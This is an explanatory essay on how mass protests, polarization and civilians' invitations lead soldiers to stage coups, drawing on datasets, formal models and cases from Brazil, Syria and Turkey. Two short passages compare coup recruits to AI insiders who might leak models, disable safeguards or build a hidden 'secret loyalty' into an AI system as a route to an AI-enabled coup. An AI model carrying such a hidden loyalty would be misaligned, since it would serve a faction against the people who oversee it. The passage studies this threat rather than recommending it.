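# Mass protest, polarization and civilian invitations to military coups, and whether AI insiders could be recruited the same way

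## What counts as a coup, a mass protest and an invitation to the army

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers, or by other people inside a state, to remove whoever governs it. *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026), a dataset covering 1950 to 2020, attributes most coups to soldiers, with high-ranking officers as the largest group, and only a small number to civilians. But civilians often play a part. In October 2025 the army of Madagascar removed President Andry Rajoelina after weeks of "Gen Z" protests against his government, and a colonel took the presidency, promising elections within 18 to 24 months. Modern Ghana's *Africa coups*, a recap from the news agency AFP, lists it among ten successful coups on the continent in five years. Elsewhere, politicians have asked officers to act. Scholars disagree about whether such protests and requests cause coups or give cover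 to officers who had already decided to act, and whether they sometimes amount to a popular mandate.

### Coup attempts

Most recent research relies on a definition from *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, by the political scientists Powell and Thyne (2011). They define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by the military or other elites within the state to unseat the sitting executive.

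The target of a coup must be the chief executive. In 1959 the Argentine military forced President Frondizi's cabinet to resign, but Frondizi stayed in office, so Powell and Thyne do not count this as a coup. Nepalese police who revolted against their officers over bad food rations were mutineers because they did not challenge the prime minister.

The people who attempt a coup must be part of the state, but they can be civilians. Mamadou Dia, the prime minister of Senegal, tried to take power in 1962 and failed because too few in the military backed him. A definition limited to the armed forces would miss his attempt and others that failed because they lacked military support, making coups look more successful than they are. Foreign governments can support a coup as long as they don't lead it. The overthrow of Mosaddeq in 1953 therefore counts, because Iranians carried it out with the CIA's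 backing. Idi Amin's removal in 1979 does not count because an invading Tanzanian army drove him out.

The act must also be illegal. During massive protests in Thailand in 2008, General Anupong bluntly advised Prime Minister Somchai to step down. Powell and Thyne class this as lawful political pressure, although a prime minister may not feel free to ignore such advice from a general. Their definition requires a visible attempt to take power, but not violence or deaths. It excludes plots and rumours, partly because the press often misses them and partly because governments have reason to invent them to justify repression.

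Powell and Thyne count a coup as successful if the plotters seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet hardliners who deposed Mikhail Gorbachev in 1991 lasted three. Powell and Thyne concede that the one-week line is "somewhat arbitrary", but it avoids having to judge the plotters' aims. An older test, from the political scientist Rosemary O'Kane, asked whether the conspirators had installed a government of their own choosing. That requires knowing what they wanted, and coup leaders nearly always claim to want democracy. The officers who took power in Mauritania in 2005, for example, held elections and barred members of the military from standing, which makes it hard to say whether they passed O'Kane's test. On their data page, Powell and Thyne now also count a week of rule by the plotters' "agents", which covers officers who installed someone else.

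The two authors built the dataset by merging fourteen earlier lists, which gave them 2,141 potential events, and checking these against news archives. This left 457 coup attempts worldwide between 1950 and 2010, or about seven and a half a year, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 attempts and the Americas 145. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become less common since, although 12 of the 18 between 2003 and 2010 succeeded.

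The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 1,161 coup events from 1945 to early 2026: 472 realized coups, 408 failed attempts and 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne leave out. Without the conspiracies, a little over half of the Cline Center's coup attempts succeeded, so the roughly even odds of success do not depend on one team's rules. Both teams' success rates leave out officers who considered a coup but never attempted one. If plotters act mainly when their chances look good, the typical discontented officer faces worse odds than these.

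### Revolutions and self-coups

In a revolution, the masses force the government out. South Korean students protested and rioted against their government in 1960, and President Syngman Rhee eventually resigned, but this was not a coup because nobody inside the state tried to seize power. Powell and Thyne found that earlier lists had recorded 43 popular protests and 153 episodes of rebel or insurgent fighting as coups, and excluded them all.

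A coup and a mass protest can overlap. In an endgame coup, the military removes a ruler during a mass uprising against him, and observers may then credit the crowd and overlook the soldiers. *Forum: A Coup at the Capitol?* (Powell, Ben Hammou and colleagues, 2022) is a set of short essays on what counts as a coup. Mwita Chacha's essay on the African Union gives the example of Egypt in February 2011, when the military forced Hosni Mubarak to resign after mass protests. The Union hardly applied its rules against unconstitutional changes of government, and declared its support for the Egyptian people's desire for democracy.

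In a self-coup, a leader already in office acts illegally to keep or enlarge power, as Alberto Fujimori did in Peru in 1992. This is close to the oldest meaning of "coup". When the French scholar Gabriel Naudé wrote about coups in 1639, he meant extraordinary acts by princes who broke the law for what they claimed was the common good. Powell and Thyne exclude the 52 self-coups in the lists they started from because the executive carries out a self-coup and nobody is trying to unseat him.

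That exclusion produced much of the argument over 6 January 2021, when supporters of Donald Trump stormed the US Capitol to stop Congress from certifying his defeat. Because Trump was still president, Powell and Ben Hammou think "self-coup" fits better than "coup". Drew Holland Kinney, in the same forum, calls the storming a coup attempt led by civilians because it aimed to keep executive authority. Amy Erica Smith and Lucas Borba prefer to classify such events by whether they remove a leader or keep one in place, and by how far they depart from the constitution. Under this scheme, Argentina's 1976 coup is an openly unconstitutional removal of a leader, while Fujimori's openly violated the constitution to keep him in power. The fall of Evo Morales in Bolivia in 2019 is harder to classify. It followed street protests over alleged electoral fraud and an army statement "recommending" that he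 resign.

People use the word "coup" even more loosely in ordinary speech. Smith and Borba tracked Google searches in the Americas and found that interest in the word rose during the impeachment of Brazil's president Dilma Rousseff in 2016 and peaked in Peru when Congress removed President Martín Vizcarra in 2020. They argue that people use the word because it carries an accusation. Those who benefit from an irregular transfer of power instead seek legitimation, meaning anything that leads others to accept the act as rightful, such as crowds, court rulings, party endorsements or promised elections. When soldiers forced President Manuel Zelaya of Honduras out of the country in 2009, the Supreme Court ratified the decision, but Powell and Thyne still list the event as a coup.

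### Disposition and ability

Political scientists separate two conditions for a coup: disposition, or whether officers want one, and ability, or whether they could carry it out and hold power afterwards.

In Niger, for example, soldiers fought forces loyal to the ruling general, Abdourahamane Tchiani, across the capital for several hours on 29 August 2026 and lost. Salah Ben Hammou's *Niger's Failed Coup Is a Warning to the Sahel's Military Rulers* (2026) describes the fighting as an apparent attempt to seize power. According to allAfrica's *Mali: The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*, the rebels were young men from the front lines of the war against jihadist groups, angry that they were short of ammunition and reinforcements. They had the disposition to rebel, but the Presidential Guard had the best equipment and Russian troops on its side. Tchiani had commanded that guard for twelve years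 when he turned against an elected president in 2023, so he had the means as well as the disposition.

Rulers try to reduce both soldiers' willingness and their ability to stage a coup, but a measure that reduces one can increase the other. Jonathan Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012) starts from the expectation that splitting the security forces into rival bodies reduces ability by making it harder for plotters to coordinate. Money and equipment should make soldiers more content and less willing to attempt a coup, but also more capable of carrying one out.

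A mass protest could make a coup more likely by changing what an officer wants or what he thinks he can get away with. It might persuade him that the president has to go, or show him that few people would defend the president. Evidence that coups follow protests is not enough by itself to distinguish these two effects.

### Protests and divided societies

"Mass protest" covers demonstrations, strikes and riots. A demonstration is a public gathering to voice a demand, and may be peaceful. In a strike people withhold their work, and a general strike that stops transport or fuel can hurt a government even if nobody gathers in the streets. A riot involves violence against people or property. A peaceful demonstration mostly shows army officers how many people are discontented, but if a riot overwhelms the police, the government may order the army to restore control, and commanders then have to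 choose between obeying, refusing and turning on the government. A single movement can go through all three kinds of protest within weeks, and the South Korean students of 1960 both demonstrated and rioted.

Polarization likewise has two levels. Elite polarization is hostility between party leaders and organized groups so deep that each finds the other's rule intolerable. Mass polarization is the same division among ordinary citizens. Either can be more severe than the other. Party leaders may see each other as enemies while most voters worry about prices, and they may still strike bargains in parliament when their voters loathe the other camp. Elite polarization can lead to a coup more directly, because party leaders are likelier than voters to know generals and to have something to offer them.

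Kinney's essay in the forum by Powell and colleagues draws on his research in the Middle East. He finds that civilians there have tended to call for coups when polarization was high and they thought elections were stacked against them. The Iraqi politician Hikmat Suleiman later explained his support for General Bakr Sidqi's 1936 coup by saying, "There was nothing left for us except the Army."

### Public appeals and private approaches

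An invitation is a request by civilians that soldiers remove a government or overrule an institution. Civilians may make it before a coup, to bring one about, or rally to the plotters once the coup has begun. They may make the request openly or secretly, which affects who learns of it.

A public appeal, such as a speech or a banner outside a barracks, shows officers that some civilians would welcome a coup, and each officer knows that his fellow officers have seen it too. The government also sees it and can start transferring unreliable commanders. A private approach reaches fewer people but allows more detail. A politician at a general's dinner table can discuss dates, cabinet posts and immunity from prosecution, and can deny the conversation later.

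Kinney's American example began in public and moved to a closed meeting. On 1 December 2020 the retired general Michael Flynn circulated on Twitter a proposal for martial law, under which federal troops would rerun the presidential election in swing states. He repeated it on television in mid-December. On 18 December Trump raised the plan at a White House meeting, where several lawyers and advisers argued against it. The plan would have kept a sitting president in power, so it was an invitation to a self-coup. The meeting fell short of a private approach to serving officers, since the argument Kinney describes was among civilians and a retired general.

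No coup followed, but Kinney thinks such appeals still do damage, because leaders who make them teach their supporters that the army's help is acceptable in exceptional circumstances. Powell and Thyne do not count an invitation by itself as a coup attempt, so their list omits appeals that soldiers ignored. Anyone who studies only coups will find many invitations and protests that preceded them, but will not learn how many others led to no coup.

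### Four explanations, and the people inside AI companies

Scholars give roughly four explanations for why mass protests and civilian invitations so often accompany coups. Some argue that protest shows officers how weak the government's support is and how others are likely to react to a coup. Others argue that organized civilian factions recruit soldiers to do what the factions cannot do themselves. More sceptical scholars argue that officers act for their own reasons, such as budgets, promotions or fear of punishment, and use the crowd as an excuse. Still others argue that some coups carry out a popular mandate, especially against rulers whom citizens cannot lawfully remove. These explanations can each be true of different coups, or of different officers in the same coup.

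The same question now arises about a much smaller group, AI insiders. These are people with privileged access to the models, training or security controls of a frontier AI developer (a company building the most capable AI systems). Like officers, they already have access to something powerful that outsiders can reach only through them. An insider could leak a model or switch off a safeguard. One with enough access might build in a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition in an AI system to serve a particular person or group, which researchers describe as one route to an AI-enabled coup. Outside groups with a cause might therefore try to recruit insiders, or to assure them that the public would approve.

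Under these definitions, the resemblance is limited. Employees of a private company are not part of the state, so an engineer who sabotages a model, even illegally, has not attempted a coup in Powell and Thyne's sense. He could take part in one only alongside officials or soldiers trying to unseat the executive, though he could also help a sitting leader with a self-coup. An engineer also commands no troops, and an employer can quickly revoke his access.

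## Protest as a signal that a coup can succeed

An officer who wants the president gone has to consider whether other officers will join him. If enough do, the government may fall, but if they stay in their barracks, he faces prison, exile or death. He can't safely ask them beforehand, because any of them might report him. Some political scientists think protest leads to coups mainly because it eases this problem. A crowd in the capital shows every officer at the same moment that the government is in trouble, which makes it safer for each to assume the others will act.

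### How a crowd helps officers coordinate

*Popular Protest and Elite Coordination in a Coup d'etat* (Casper and Tyson, 2014) turns this idea into a formal model with a leader, citizens and an elite whose members could stage a coup. Citizens and elite members cannot directly observe the leader's capacity to survive a challenge, but each has a private impression of it. A citizen's impression might come from seeing a policeman fail to act or hearing that a cousin in the army was paid late.

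Citizens who think the leader is weak are more likely to protest. They face a coordination problem much like the officers', since protesting is dangerous when few others join. Turnout publicly combines many people's private impressions of the regime, so a protest of a hundred thousand gives a colonel good evidence that the leader is weak, while a single citizen's opinion would tell him little.

The colonel learns about his colleagues from the protest, as well as about the leader. The protest is a public signal, meaning that every officer sees it and knows the others have seen it too. Casper and Tyson find that elites "overreact" to protest because it is public. Each officer gives the crowd more weight than it deserves as evidence about the leader, because he expects the other officers to act on it.

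Protest can have this effect even if the protesters don't want a coup and the officers don't share their grievances. It changes officers' beliefs about their ability to carry out a coup, which is one of the two conditions for a coup, and it need not change the other, their disposition.

### An example with two officers

This example uses invented numbers and is much simpler than Casper and Tyson's model. Two officers are each deciding whether to join a coup. The regime is weak with probability 0.3 and strong with probability 0.7. The coup succeeds only if the regime is weak and both officers join. Each officer gains 10 if the coup succeeds, loses 10 if he joins and it fails, and gets 0 if he stays out.

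With no further information, each officer should expect to lose from a joint coup. It succeeds three times in ten, so its expected value to each of them is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 10 = −4.

Now suppose a large protest occurs with probability 0.6 if the regime is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. Once the officers see a protest, Bayes' rule gives the new probability that the regime is weak:

0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.18 / 0.32 = 0.5625

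If both officers move whenever there is a protest, each has an expected payoff of 0.5625 × 10 − 0.4375 × 10 = +1.25, so the coup is now worth attempting.

Suppose instead that there is no protest, but each officer may get an equally informative private report that the regime is weak. He gets one with probability 0.6 if the regime is weak and 0.2 if it is strong. Given the state of the regime, whether one officer gets a report is independent of whether the other does. Each plans to move only if he gets one. An officer who gets a report thinks the regime is weak with probability 0.5625, just as he would after a protest. But even if the regime is weak, his colleague has only a 0.6 chance of having received a report too. The coup succeeds with probability 0.5625 × 0.6 = 0.3375, and the officer's expected payoff is −3.25.

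| What the officers know and do | Chance the regime is weak | Chance the other officer moves if it is weak | Chance the coup succeeds | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No news, both move | 30% | 100% | 30% | −4 |
| Public protest, both move | 56.25% | 100% | 56.25% | +1.25 |
| Private reports, each moves only on his own | 56.25% | 60% | 33.75% | −3.25 |

The evidence about the regime is equally strong in the last two rows, so the whole difference of 4.5 comes from the protest being public. A private report would have to be much more convincing to make up for that, because an officer relying on one would need to be more than 83% sure that the regime was weak, compared with 50% if he could count on his colleague.

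Officers who respond to protest in this way will still make mistakes. When they attempt a coup after a protest, there is a 44% chance that the regime is strong and the coup fails. There is also a 40% chance that a weak regime faces no large protest, in which case both officers stay in barracks and the regime survives.

The public protest can make a coup possible, but it doesn't guarantee one. If each officer expects the other to stay put, he would lose 10 by moving alone, so both stay put and neither has reason to regret it. When public information is precise enough, the participants can settle on either rebelling or abstaining. Malis and Smith (2022), who study how foreign diplomatic support affects a threatened regime, describe this as a standard result for global games, which are models in which people with slightly different information decide whether to join an action that needs enough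 participants to succeed.

### Press freedom

Casper and Tyson's model also implies that protest should help plotters more where the press is free. Citizens who read accurate news have more similar impressions of the leader, so they are more likely to turn out together when he is weak and stay home when he is strong. Crowd size therefore tracks his strength more closely. Under heavy censorship, a crowd may be small only because people didn't know what their neighbours thought.

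To test this, the two researchers combined protest data from the Cross-National Time-Series Archive with a list of coups from the Center for Systemic Peace. They found that protests made coup attempts more likely, and more so where the press was freer. The Journalist's Resource, a website that summarizes research for reporters, gives their main estimate as a change in the effect of protest that is "almost four times bigger" when a country moves from a partly free press to a fully free one, presumably compared with a move from an unfree press to a partly free one. This ratio shows where protest matters most, but not how likely a coup is in either kind of country.

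Casper and Tyson illustrate this with Libya in 2011. Muammar Gaddafi allowed no independent press and almost no social media, so in their view the protests gave ambitious members of his elite little information about whether a coup could succeed. Rebels backed by NATO overthrew him, and there was no palace coup. They suggest that censorship may also explain why the Arab Spring didn't produce more coups. The Libyan case alone doesn't show how much censorship mattered compared with the other ways Gaddafi protected himself against his army.

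The result on press freedom is stronger evidence for signaling than a simple link between protest and coups, because many other explanations wouldn't predict it. The opposite result would also have been plausible, since people can march over small complaints where protest is legal and fairly safe, and officers should then learn less from a protest. But countries with a free press differ from others in many ways besides how well their citizens are informed. A free press also shows protests to people abroad, and plotters may care as much about how foreign governments react as about how their colleagues do.

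### Protest in the capital and peaceful protest

*Squeaky Wheels and Troop Loyalty* (Johnson and Thyne, 2018) accepts that protest helps coup plotters coordinate, and argues that it also marks the government as illegitimate, signals that reforms after a coup would be well received, and makes other countries less likely to punish the new rulers. Johnson and Thyne expected these effects to be strongest when protest was peaceful or close to the capital, where officers and diplomats are almost certain to notice it.

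To test whether protest signals that a coup can succeed, Johnson and Thyne used records of individual events from the Social, Political, and Economic Event Database, which let them separate protests by place and by whether they were violent. Yearly totals can't do this, because they count a march on the presidential palace together with a riot in a distant province. The sample runs from 1951 to 2005. *How Domestic Protests Influence Coups*, Peace Science Digest's summary of the article, reports that the sample includes 403 coup attempts in 150 countries. It also reports that protest near a capital raised the likelihood of a coup by nearly 250%, while protest elsewhere raised it only slightly. Nonviolent protest raised it by nearly 75% and violent protest by 13%.

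The digest concludes from the last two figures that nonviolent protest is "six times more effective" at bringing about a coup, but this compares only the increases in risk. If the risk without protest is 100, it rises to 175 with peaceful protest and 113 with violent protest, so a coup is about one and a half times as likely with peaceful protest as with violent protest.

The percentages also sound more alarming than the underlying risks, which the digest doesn't give but which can be roughly estimated from the sample size. If all 150 countries had existed for all 55 years, 403 attempts would average just under 5 per country every 100 years, or about 0.4 every 100 months. The true averages are somewhat higher because many of these countries became independent during the period.

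Suppose, for illustration, that the risk of a coup attempt without protest is 0.4% a month and that the digest's percentages apply to monthly risk. Protest near the capital would raise the risk to 1.4%, peaceful protest to 0.7% and violent protest to about 0.45%. If the percentages apply to a yearly risk of 5% instead, protest near the capital would raise it to about 17%. In either case, officers would not attempt a coup during most periods of protest near the capital.

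The pattern in the figures for 1951 to 2005 may also have changed over time. Yukawa, Hidaka and colleagues (2022), in *Coup d’état and a democratic signal*, argue that peaceful protest became useful to plotters only after the Cold War, when international opinion turned against coups. Officers who seized power now had to present themselves as democrats, and they could do so convincingly by acting during a peaceful mass protest. Foreign governments view nonviolent movements favorably. A peaceful crowd is also a sign that whoever takes over will hold moderate views and keep order, whereas soldiers who step in during a riot can't claim the same legitimacy. In their statistical analysis, only nonviolent protests after the Cold War meaningfully prompted coup attempts. They also examine Mubarak's removal in Egypt in 2011 as a case study.

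Yukawa and colleagues' finding is hard to explain only by coordination among officers. Officers in 1965 were as afraid of moving alone as officers in 1995, and a riot that overwhelms the police is at least as visible as a march. If protest prompted coups only by showing that the regime was weak, it should have done so in both periods, and riots should have too. The finding makes more sense if plotters also consider how outsiders will treat them afterwards. The two explanations are compatible, because an officer who knows that foreign governments will tolerate a coup has one more reason to expect his colleagues to join it. The type of protest may matter differently during insurgencies, when only strikes seem to make coups more likely.

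### Coups to head off a revolution

These accounts treat the crowd as an opportunity for officers, but Dorsch and Maarek (2015), in *Rent seeking, revolutionary threat and coups in non-democracies*, treat it as a danger to them. They note that, excluding foreign interventions, coups by members of the elite accounted for 75% of irregular changes of leader in autocracies between 1875 and 2004. Revolutions were much rarer, they argue, because elites often replace a hated ruler before the public can bring down the whole system.

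The model has a ruler, an elite and a population of workers. The ruler keeps the elite loyal by giving it rents, meaning income that depends on political favour, such as profits from a protected monopoly. Rents damage the economy, and a bad ruler does more damage than a good one when providing the same amount. Workers can't tell which kind of ruler they have. They judge him by their living standards, which also depend on luck, so a bad year makes them think worse of him. If they become sure enough that he is bad, they revolt, and the elite permanently loses its rents.

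The elite can stage a coup before the workers revolt, replacing the ruler with one of its own members. The workers know nothing about the new ruler, so their beliefs return to where they started, which can save the system. Suppose, as an invented example, that rents will cost workers 2 next year under a good ruler and 8 under a bad one, and that a revolt would cost them 6 but end the rents. At even odds they expect to lose 5 to rents, so they don't revolt. After a terrible harvest they think the ruler has only a one in five chance of being good, so their expected loss rises to 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 and they are ready to revolt. A coup brings in an unknown successor, which returns the odds to even and the expected loss to 5, so they don't revolt.

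If the workers lost only 4 by revolting, they would also rise against the successor, and the elite would gain nothing by changing rulers. So in this model, a coup helps the elite when people blame the ruler, unless they are ready to overthrow any ruler the elite might pick.

Dorsch and Maarek's basic model has no protests, because the elite always acts in time to prevent them. In an extended version, the elite learns how angry workers are only when a revolt begins. It then stages a coup in the hope of stopping the revolt, though workers may carry on if doing so requires little sacrifice. Workers know the elite will respond this way when they decide whether to revolt, so some protest because they expect the army to remove the ruler.

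Dorsch and Maarek treat the elite as a single player and deliberately leave out the coordination problem that is central to Casper and Tyson's model. Both models nonetheless predict that coups will follow protests, so that pattern doesn't distinguish them, and what happens after a coup doesn't easily do so either. Dorsch and Maarek point out that the 2014 coup in Burkina Faso calmed the protests, at least for a time, as their theory would suggest. But officers who had merely seen an opportunity to take power would also have wanted the protesters to go home, and protesters often do go home once they have got rid of a president.

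To test their prediction, Dorsch and Maarek looked at 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 1991 to 2007. Of 668 country-years (one country observed for one year), 46 had a coup attempt, or about 7%. They measured unrest by adding up the days of rioting in each year, and used the logarithm of the total so that a few extreme years wouldn't dominate. Years with a coup attempt averaged 72 days of riots, compared with 47 in other years.

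They compared each country with itself over time and allowed for shocks common to all countries in a given year. A typical increase in rioting (one standard deviation) went with a rise of about 4.4 percentage points in the risk of a coup attempt. Moving from the calmest tenth of country-years to the most riotous went with a rise of 12.5 points, nearly twice the average risk. The pattern was similar in a larger sample of 105 countries from 1962 to 2002, in which about 7.6% of country-years had a coup attempt.

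An economic crisis could cause both riots and coups, and a coup could itself set off riots. Dorsch and Maarek tried to isolate the effect of riots on coups by using drought as an instrument, a source of variation that should affect coups only through riots. Drought in one year makes riots more likely in the next two, and a coup can't cause a drought. With this method and controls for growth, income and political institutions, the estimated effect of a typical increase in rioting on the probability of a coup rose to 12 percentage points.

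That larger estimate is less reliable than the smaller one. Drought predicts riots only modestly. The F-statistic, the usual measure of an instrument's strength, is 6.7 here, below the common rule-of-thumb minimum of 10. Dorsch and Maarek call their instruments "reasonably strong", but their standard error implies a range of about 1 to 23 points, and weak instruments can make even that range unreliable. Drought might also lead to coups in ways other than riots. It can leave the government short of money and delay soldiers' pay, and controlling for economic growth may not fully account for these effects.

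Their African results also seem to conflict with those of Yukawa and colleagues, which suggest that only peaceful protest matters after the Cold War. Dorsch and Maarek found that riots raised the risk of a coup between 1991 and 2007. Riots often break out alongside peaceful demonstrations, so a count of riot days may partly pick up the effect of the demonstrations. Or African elites may have feared revolution whether or not foreign governments approved of the crowd.

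### Crowds that defend a ruler

An officer planning a coup also has to consider the people who might protest against him. In *Media Freedom in the Shadow of a Coup*, by Boleslavsky, Shadmehr and Sonin, citizens can protest to remove a ruler or to restore one whom the army has just deposed. The paper contrasts two Soviet cases. In 1964, Leonid Brezhnev and his allies removed Nikita Khrushchev, and the public found out only afterward. In 1991, when hardliners moved against Mikhail Gorbachev, the press was partly free, and his supporters began mass protests that evening, which helped defeat the coup. According to the paper, protest also helped reverse the coups in Venezuela in 2002, where Hugo Chávez returned to office after the military had forced him out, and in Turkey in 2016.

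In the model, one officer must decide whether to turn on the ruler. He gains most from a successful coup, somewhat less from keeping his present post, and nothing if the coup fails or the public overthrows the regime. Citizens want to keep a good ruler and remove a bad one, but they don't know which they have. The officer must therefore estimate how likely they are to restore the ruler after a coup, and how likely they are to overthrow the regime if he does nothing.

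In the paper's illustration, the officer values his present post 80% as much as the top job. As long as the regime looks secure, he attempts a coup only if the chance that citizens will restore the ruler is below 20%. The chance falls below that level once citizens think the ruler is more than 30% likely to be bad, but they protest against him only when they think this is more than 50% likely. Between 30% and 50%, the officer attempts a coup even though nobody is protesting, because citizens who don't object to the ruler enough to protest against him may still not care enough to protest for his return. Above 50%, the officer has a further reason to act, since he may lose his own position if he waits.

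A coup without any protest is therefore consistent with the idea that officers gauge public opinion. Counting protesters can also mislead them, because a president who faces a huge hostile crowd may still have millions of supporters who would fill the streets the day after a coup.

Boleslavsky and colleagues also ask how much press freedom a ruler would choose. If he fears only a popular uprising, he allows none, because uninformed citizens are less likely to revolt. If he also fears a coup and the public already thinks badly of him, he is better off with a free press. Citizens will defend him if the news is good, so the officer will hold back. Bad news does him little harm, because the officer would have attempted a coup anyway.

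The result is stronger when the officer knows things about the ruler that citizens don't. Citizens then take the coup as a sign that the ruler was bad and are slower to defend him. The officer can exploit this by sometimes deposing a good ruler. In this version, the ruler prefers a free press whatever citizens initially think of him.

This is a theoretical argument supported by examples, and it relies on strong assumptions. The ruler must decide how free the press will be before he knows whether he is good or bad, and he can't restrict it once he finds out. The model also has only one officer, so it leaves out an officer's fear that others won't join the coup.

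Casper and Tyson found that a free press makes protest more dangerous to a leader, while Boleslavsky and colleagues think a free press can protect him from his own officers. Both could be right, because a free press may make coups rarer overall but more likely in weeks when a large crowd is demanding that the leader leave office.

Some evidence fits the view that openness protects against coups. Researchers writing for GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, measured how much credible economic data each government published and found fewer coups where governments published more, in democracies and autocracies alike. But their measure covers only official statistics, and a government can publish reliable inflation figures while jailing reporters. Boleslavsky and colleagues also describe a different explanation for openness, from the political scientists Hollyer, Rosendorff and Vreeland,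 in which a ruler allows transparency because it makes his regime more fragile. His rivals then hesitate to attack him for fear that an uprising will remove them all from power.

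## Civilian factions that recruit soldiers

A civilian faction that wants its opponents out of office but has no troops looks for officers who will remove them. A crowd can encourage officers to stage a coup without asking them to, but politicians, party organizers and business owners sometimes ask directly. They can also offer money, favorable newspaper coverage and people to serve as ministers in the next cabinet. Some scholars therefore think that civilians initiate many military coups.

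### Brazil's army as arbiter

The classic account of civilians recruiting soldiers is Stepan's study of Brazil, *Os Militares na Política*, which appeared in English in 1971 as *The Military in Politics*. Stepan used military academy files, newspaper editorials and interviews with civilian and military leaders to argue that the armed forces followed a "moderating pattern" between 1945 and 1964. When a president and his opponents reached a crisis, civilian elites called on the army to arbitrate. The army might depose the president, but it soon handed power back to civilians.

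The name comes from Brazil's constitution of 1824, which gave the emperor a "moderating power" to settle disputes among the other branches of government. After the monarchy fell in 1889, the army informally took over this role. In *Os Militares como Árbitros da Nação (I)*, Codato summarizes Stepan's argument that the army's interventions rested on unwritten norms that both civilians and soldiers accepted.

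These norms also restrained the army. Before the 1960s most officers doubted they were qualified to govern and thought civilians had a better claim to power. In 1955 a movement tried to stop President-elect Juscelino Kubitschek and his vice-president, João Goulart, from taking office. Stepan thinks it failed largely because setting aside the election would have meant a joint government of civilians and soldiers, which many officers considered illegitimate. One of them, General Humberto Castello Branco, warned that year that such a regime would take power by force, keep it by force and lose it by force.

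If Stepan is right, asking the army for help was less reckless than it looks, because a politician could expect the soldiers to remove his rival and then return to barracks, leaving him free to compete for the vacant office.

In 1964 the army overthrew Goulart, who had become president in 1961, and stayed in power. Castello Branco became the first president of a military regime that lasted until 1985. Nine days after the coup, the commanders decreed that their revolution "legitimates itself" and did not need the approval of Congress. Within two days they had removed 40 legislators, suspended the political rights of 100 public figures for ten years and forced 122 officers to retire. Stepan argues that the army stayed because officers no longer believed civilians could solve the country's problems and had come to think they could do it themselves. The United States encouraged the change, partly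 by withholding aid from Goulart's government while helping state governors who opposed him, but Stepan thinks this strengthened tendencies that already existed in Brazil.

Many prominent civilians welcomed the coup. The Brazilian bar association celebrated it, according to the magazine Pesquisa FAPESP, and in July 1964 the Catholic bishops' conference presented it as an answer to popular fears of communism. But the public had not clearly asked for it. According to the news site The Brazilian Report, polls from the time, unpublished for more than forty years, found that 70% of Brazilians backed Goulart's actions as president and 51% would have given him another term. His opponents were concentrated in business and the press, and all the major newspapers supported his removal.

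Critics think Stepan's model presents the army too favorably. Mello (2020), in *Relações civis-militares no Brasil*, reports the objection that talk of "moderation" hides the army's antidemocratic tradition and its role as an instrument of one social class and a source of instability. An army that repeatedly intervenes on the same side is not a neutral arbiter. The historian Marcos Napolitano, also quoted in Pesquisa FAPESP, accepts that civilians were vital to the coalition behind the 1964 coup but calls the military its principal agents, and says they gave civilians a secondary political role afterwards. Pitts, in *Until the Storm Passes*, argues that the regime contributed to its own fall by alienating the civilian politicians who had helped bring it to power.

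### Why politicians take the risk

Scholars of civil-military relations have usually assumed that politicians want the army under civilian control, because a politician who invites soldiers into politics may later have to obey them. Kinney (2019), in *Politicians at Arms*, asks why some politicians nonetheless recruit officers for coups. He attributes this to the combination of polarization and stacked elections, both of which he also stresses in his forum essay. Politicians who faced both accepted military influence in exchange for removing their rivals.

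Elite polarization is not enough by itself to produce an invitation, because a politician who loathes the government but expects to win the next election can wait for the vote. Having no chance of winning is not enough either, since a politician who can live with the government has little reason to risk a plot.

Kinney's Syrian case centres on Akram al-Hawrani, a socialist from Hama who built his following in the countryside. In 1951 Hawrani helped Colonel Adib al-Shishakli unseat the prime minister, Ma'ruf Dawalibi. He had already placed loyal socialists in the military academy at Homs, which gave him sympathizers among the officers. In an essay for the online magazine Jadaliyya, Kinney also credits him with orchestrating all three of Syria's 1949 coups and those of 1952 and 1954, and says he personally led a mutiny at the Qatana garrison in 1957.

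Placing supporters in a military academy takes years, unlike asking a general to act during a crisis, but the resulting officers need little persuading because they already share the politician's aims. Kinney writes that by the late 1950s a Syrian officer was a Ba'thist or a Communist first and a soldier second, with some party members in uniform and others in suits. Shared party membership also makes it harder to say that civilians started a coup, since they and the officers may have planned it together.

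The army's rule after 1951 ended when Shishakli fell in 1954. *The Conflict between Political Factions of the Syrian Military Establishment, 1954-1958* (Mamoun, 2023) describes a return to parliamentary life and competing parties over the next four years. The Ba'th Party's civilian leaders fared worse after the coup of March 1963. Michel Aflaq and Salah al-Din al-Bitar disliked military rule but endorsed the party's Military Committee when it seized power. The party's civilians and officers then fought each other for control until one of the officers, Hafez al-Assad, defeated his rivals.

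In Turkey, İsmet İnönü first refused to support a coup and later encouraged one. Plotters sought the backing of his Republican People's Party in the 1940s and 1950s, and he turned them down. He began to change his mind in 1959 and 1960, as the governing Democratic Party became more autocratic and his own party came to prefer military intervention to continued Democratic Party rule. In April 1960 he told a group of retired officers at his home that it was up to them and the military to protect Turkish society. The army seized power the following month. His change of mind fits Kinney's explanation well, although it doesn't show that the officers would not have acted without him.

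Kinney's evidence comes from British diplomatic papers, Arabic memoirs and Polity data, which rate how democratic a country is. *Politicians at Arms* (Kinney 2018), the dissertation that shares the article's title, also draws on French consular reports and party manifestos. The documents and memoirs record conversations that statistics miss, but each has its biases. A retired politician may exaggerate his part in a coup that people remember fondly and deny any part in one that ended badly, and diplomats heard a lot of gossip. Kinney also selected cases in which politicians did recruit soldiers. Measuring how often polarization and unfair elections lead to recruitment would require counting the politicians excluded from power who instead went into exile, boycotted elections or made peace with the government.

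Recruitment could matter even when officers already want a coup. Kinney argues that civilian allies change how soldiers see their opportunity to intervene, so in the terms used for protest, they affect ability as well as disposition. Civilian allies also weaken the defence against later coups. Civilians can best keep the army out of politics by all agreeing not to use it, and any faction that benefits from the army's interference has a reason to break that agreement.

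### Support before and after a coup

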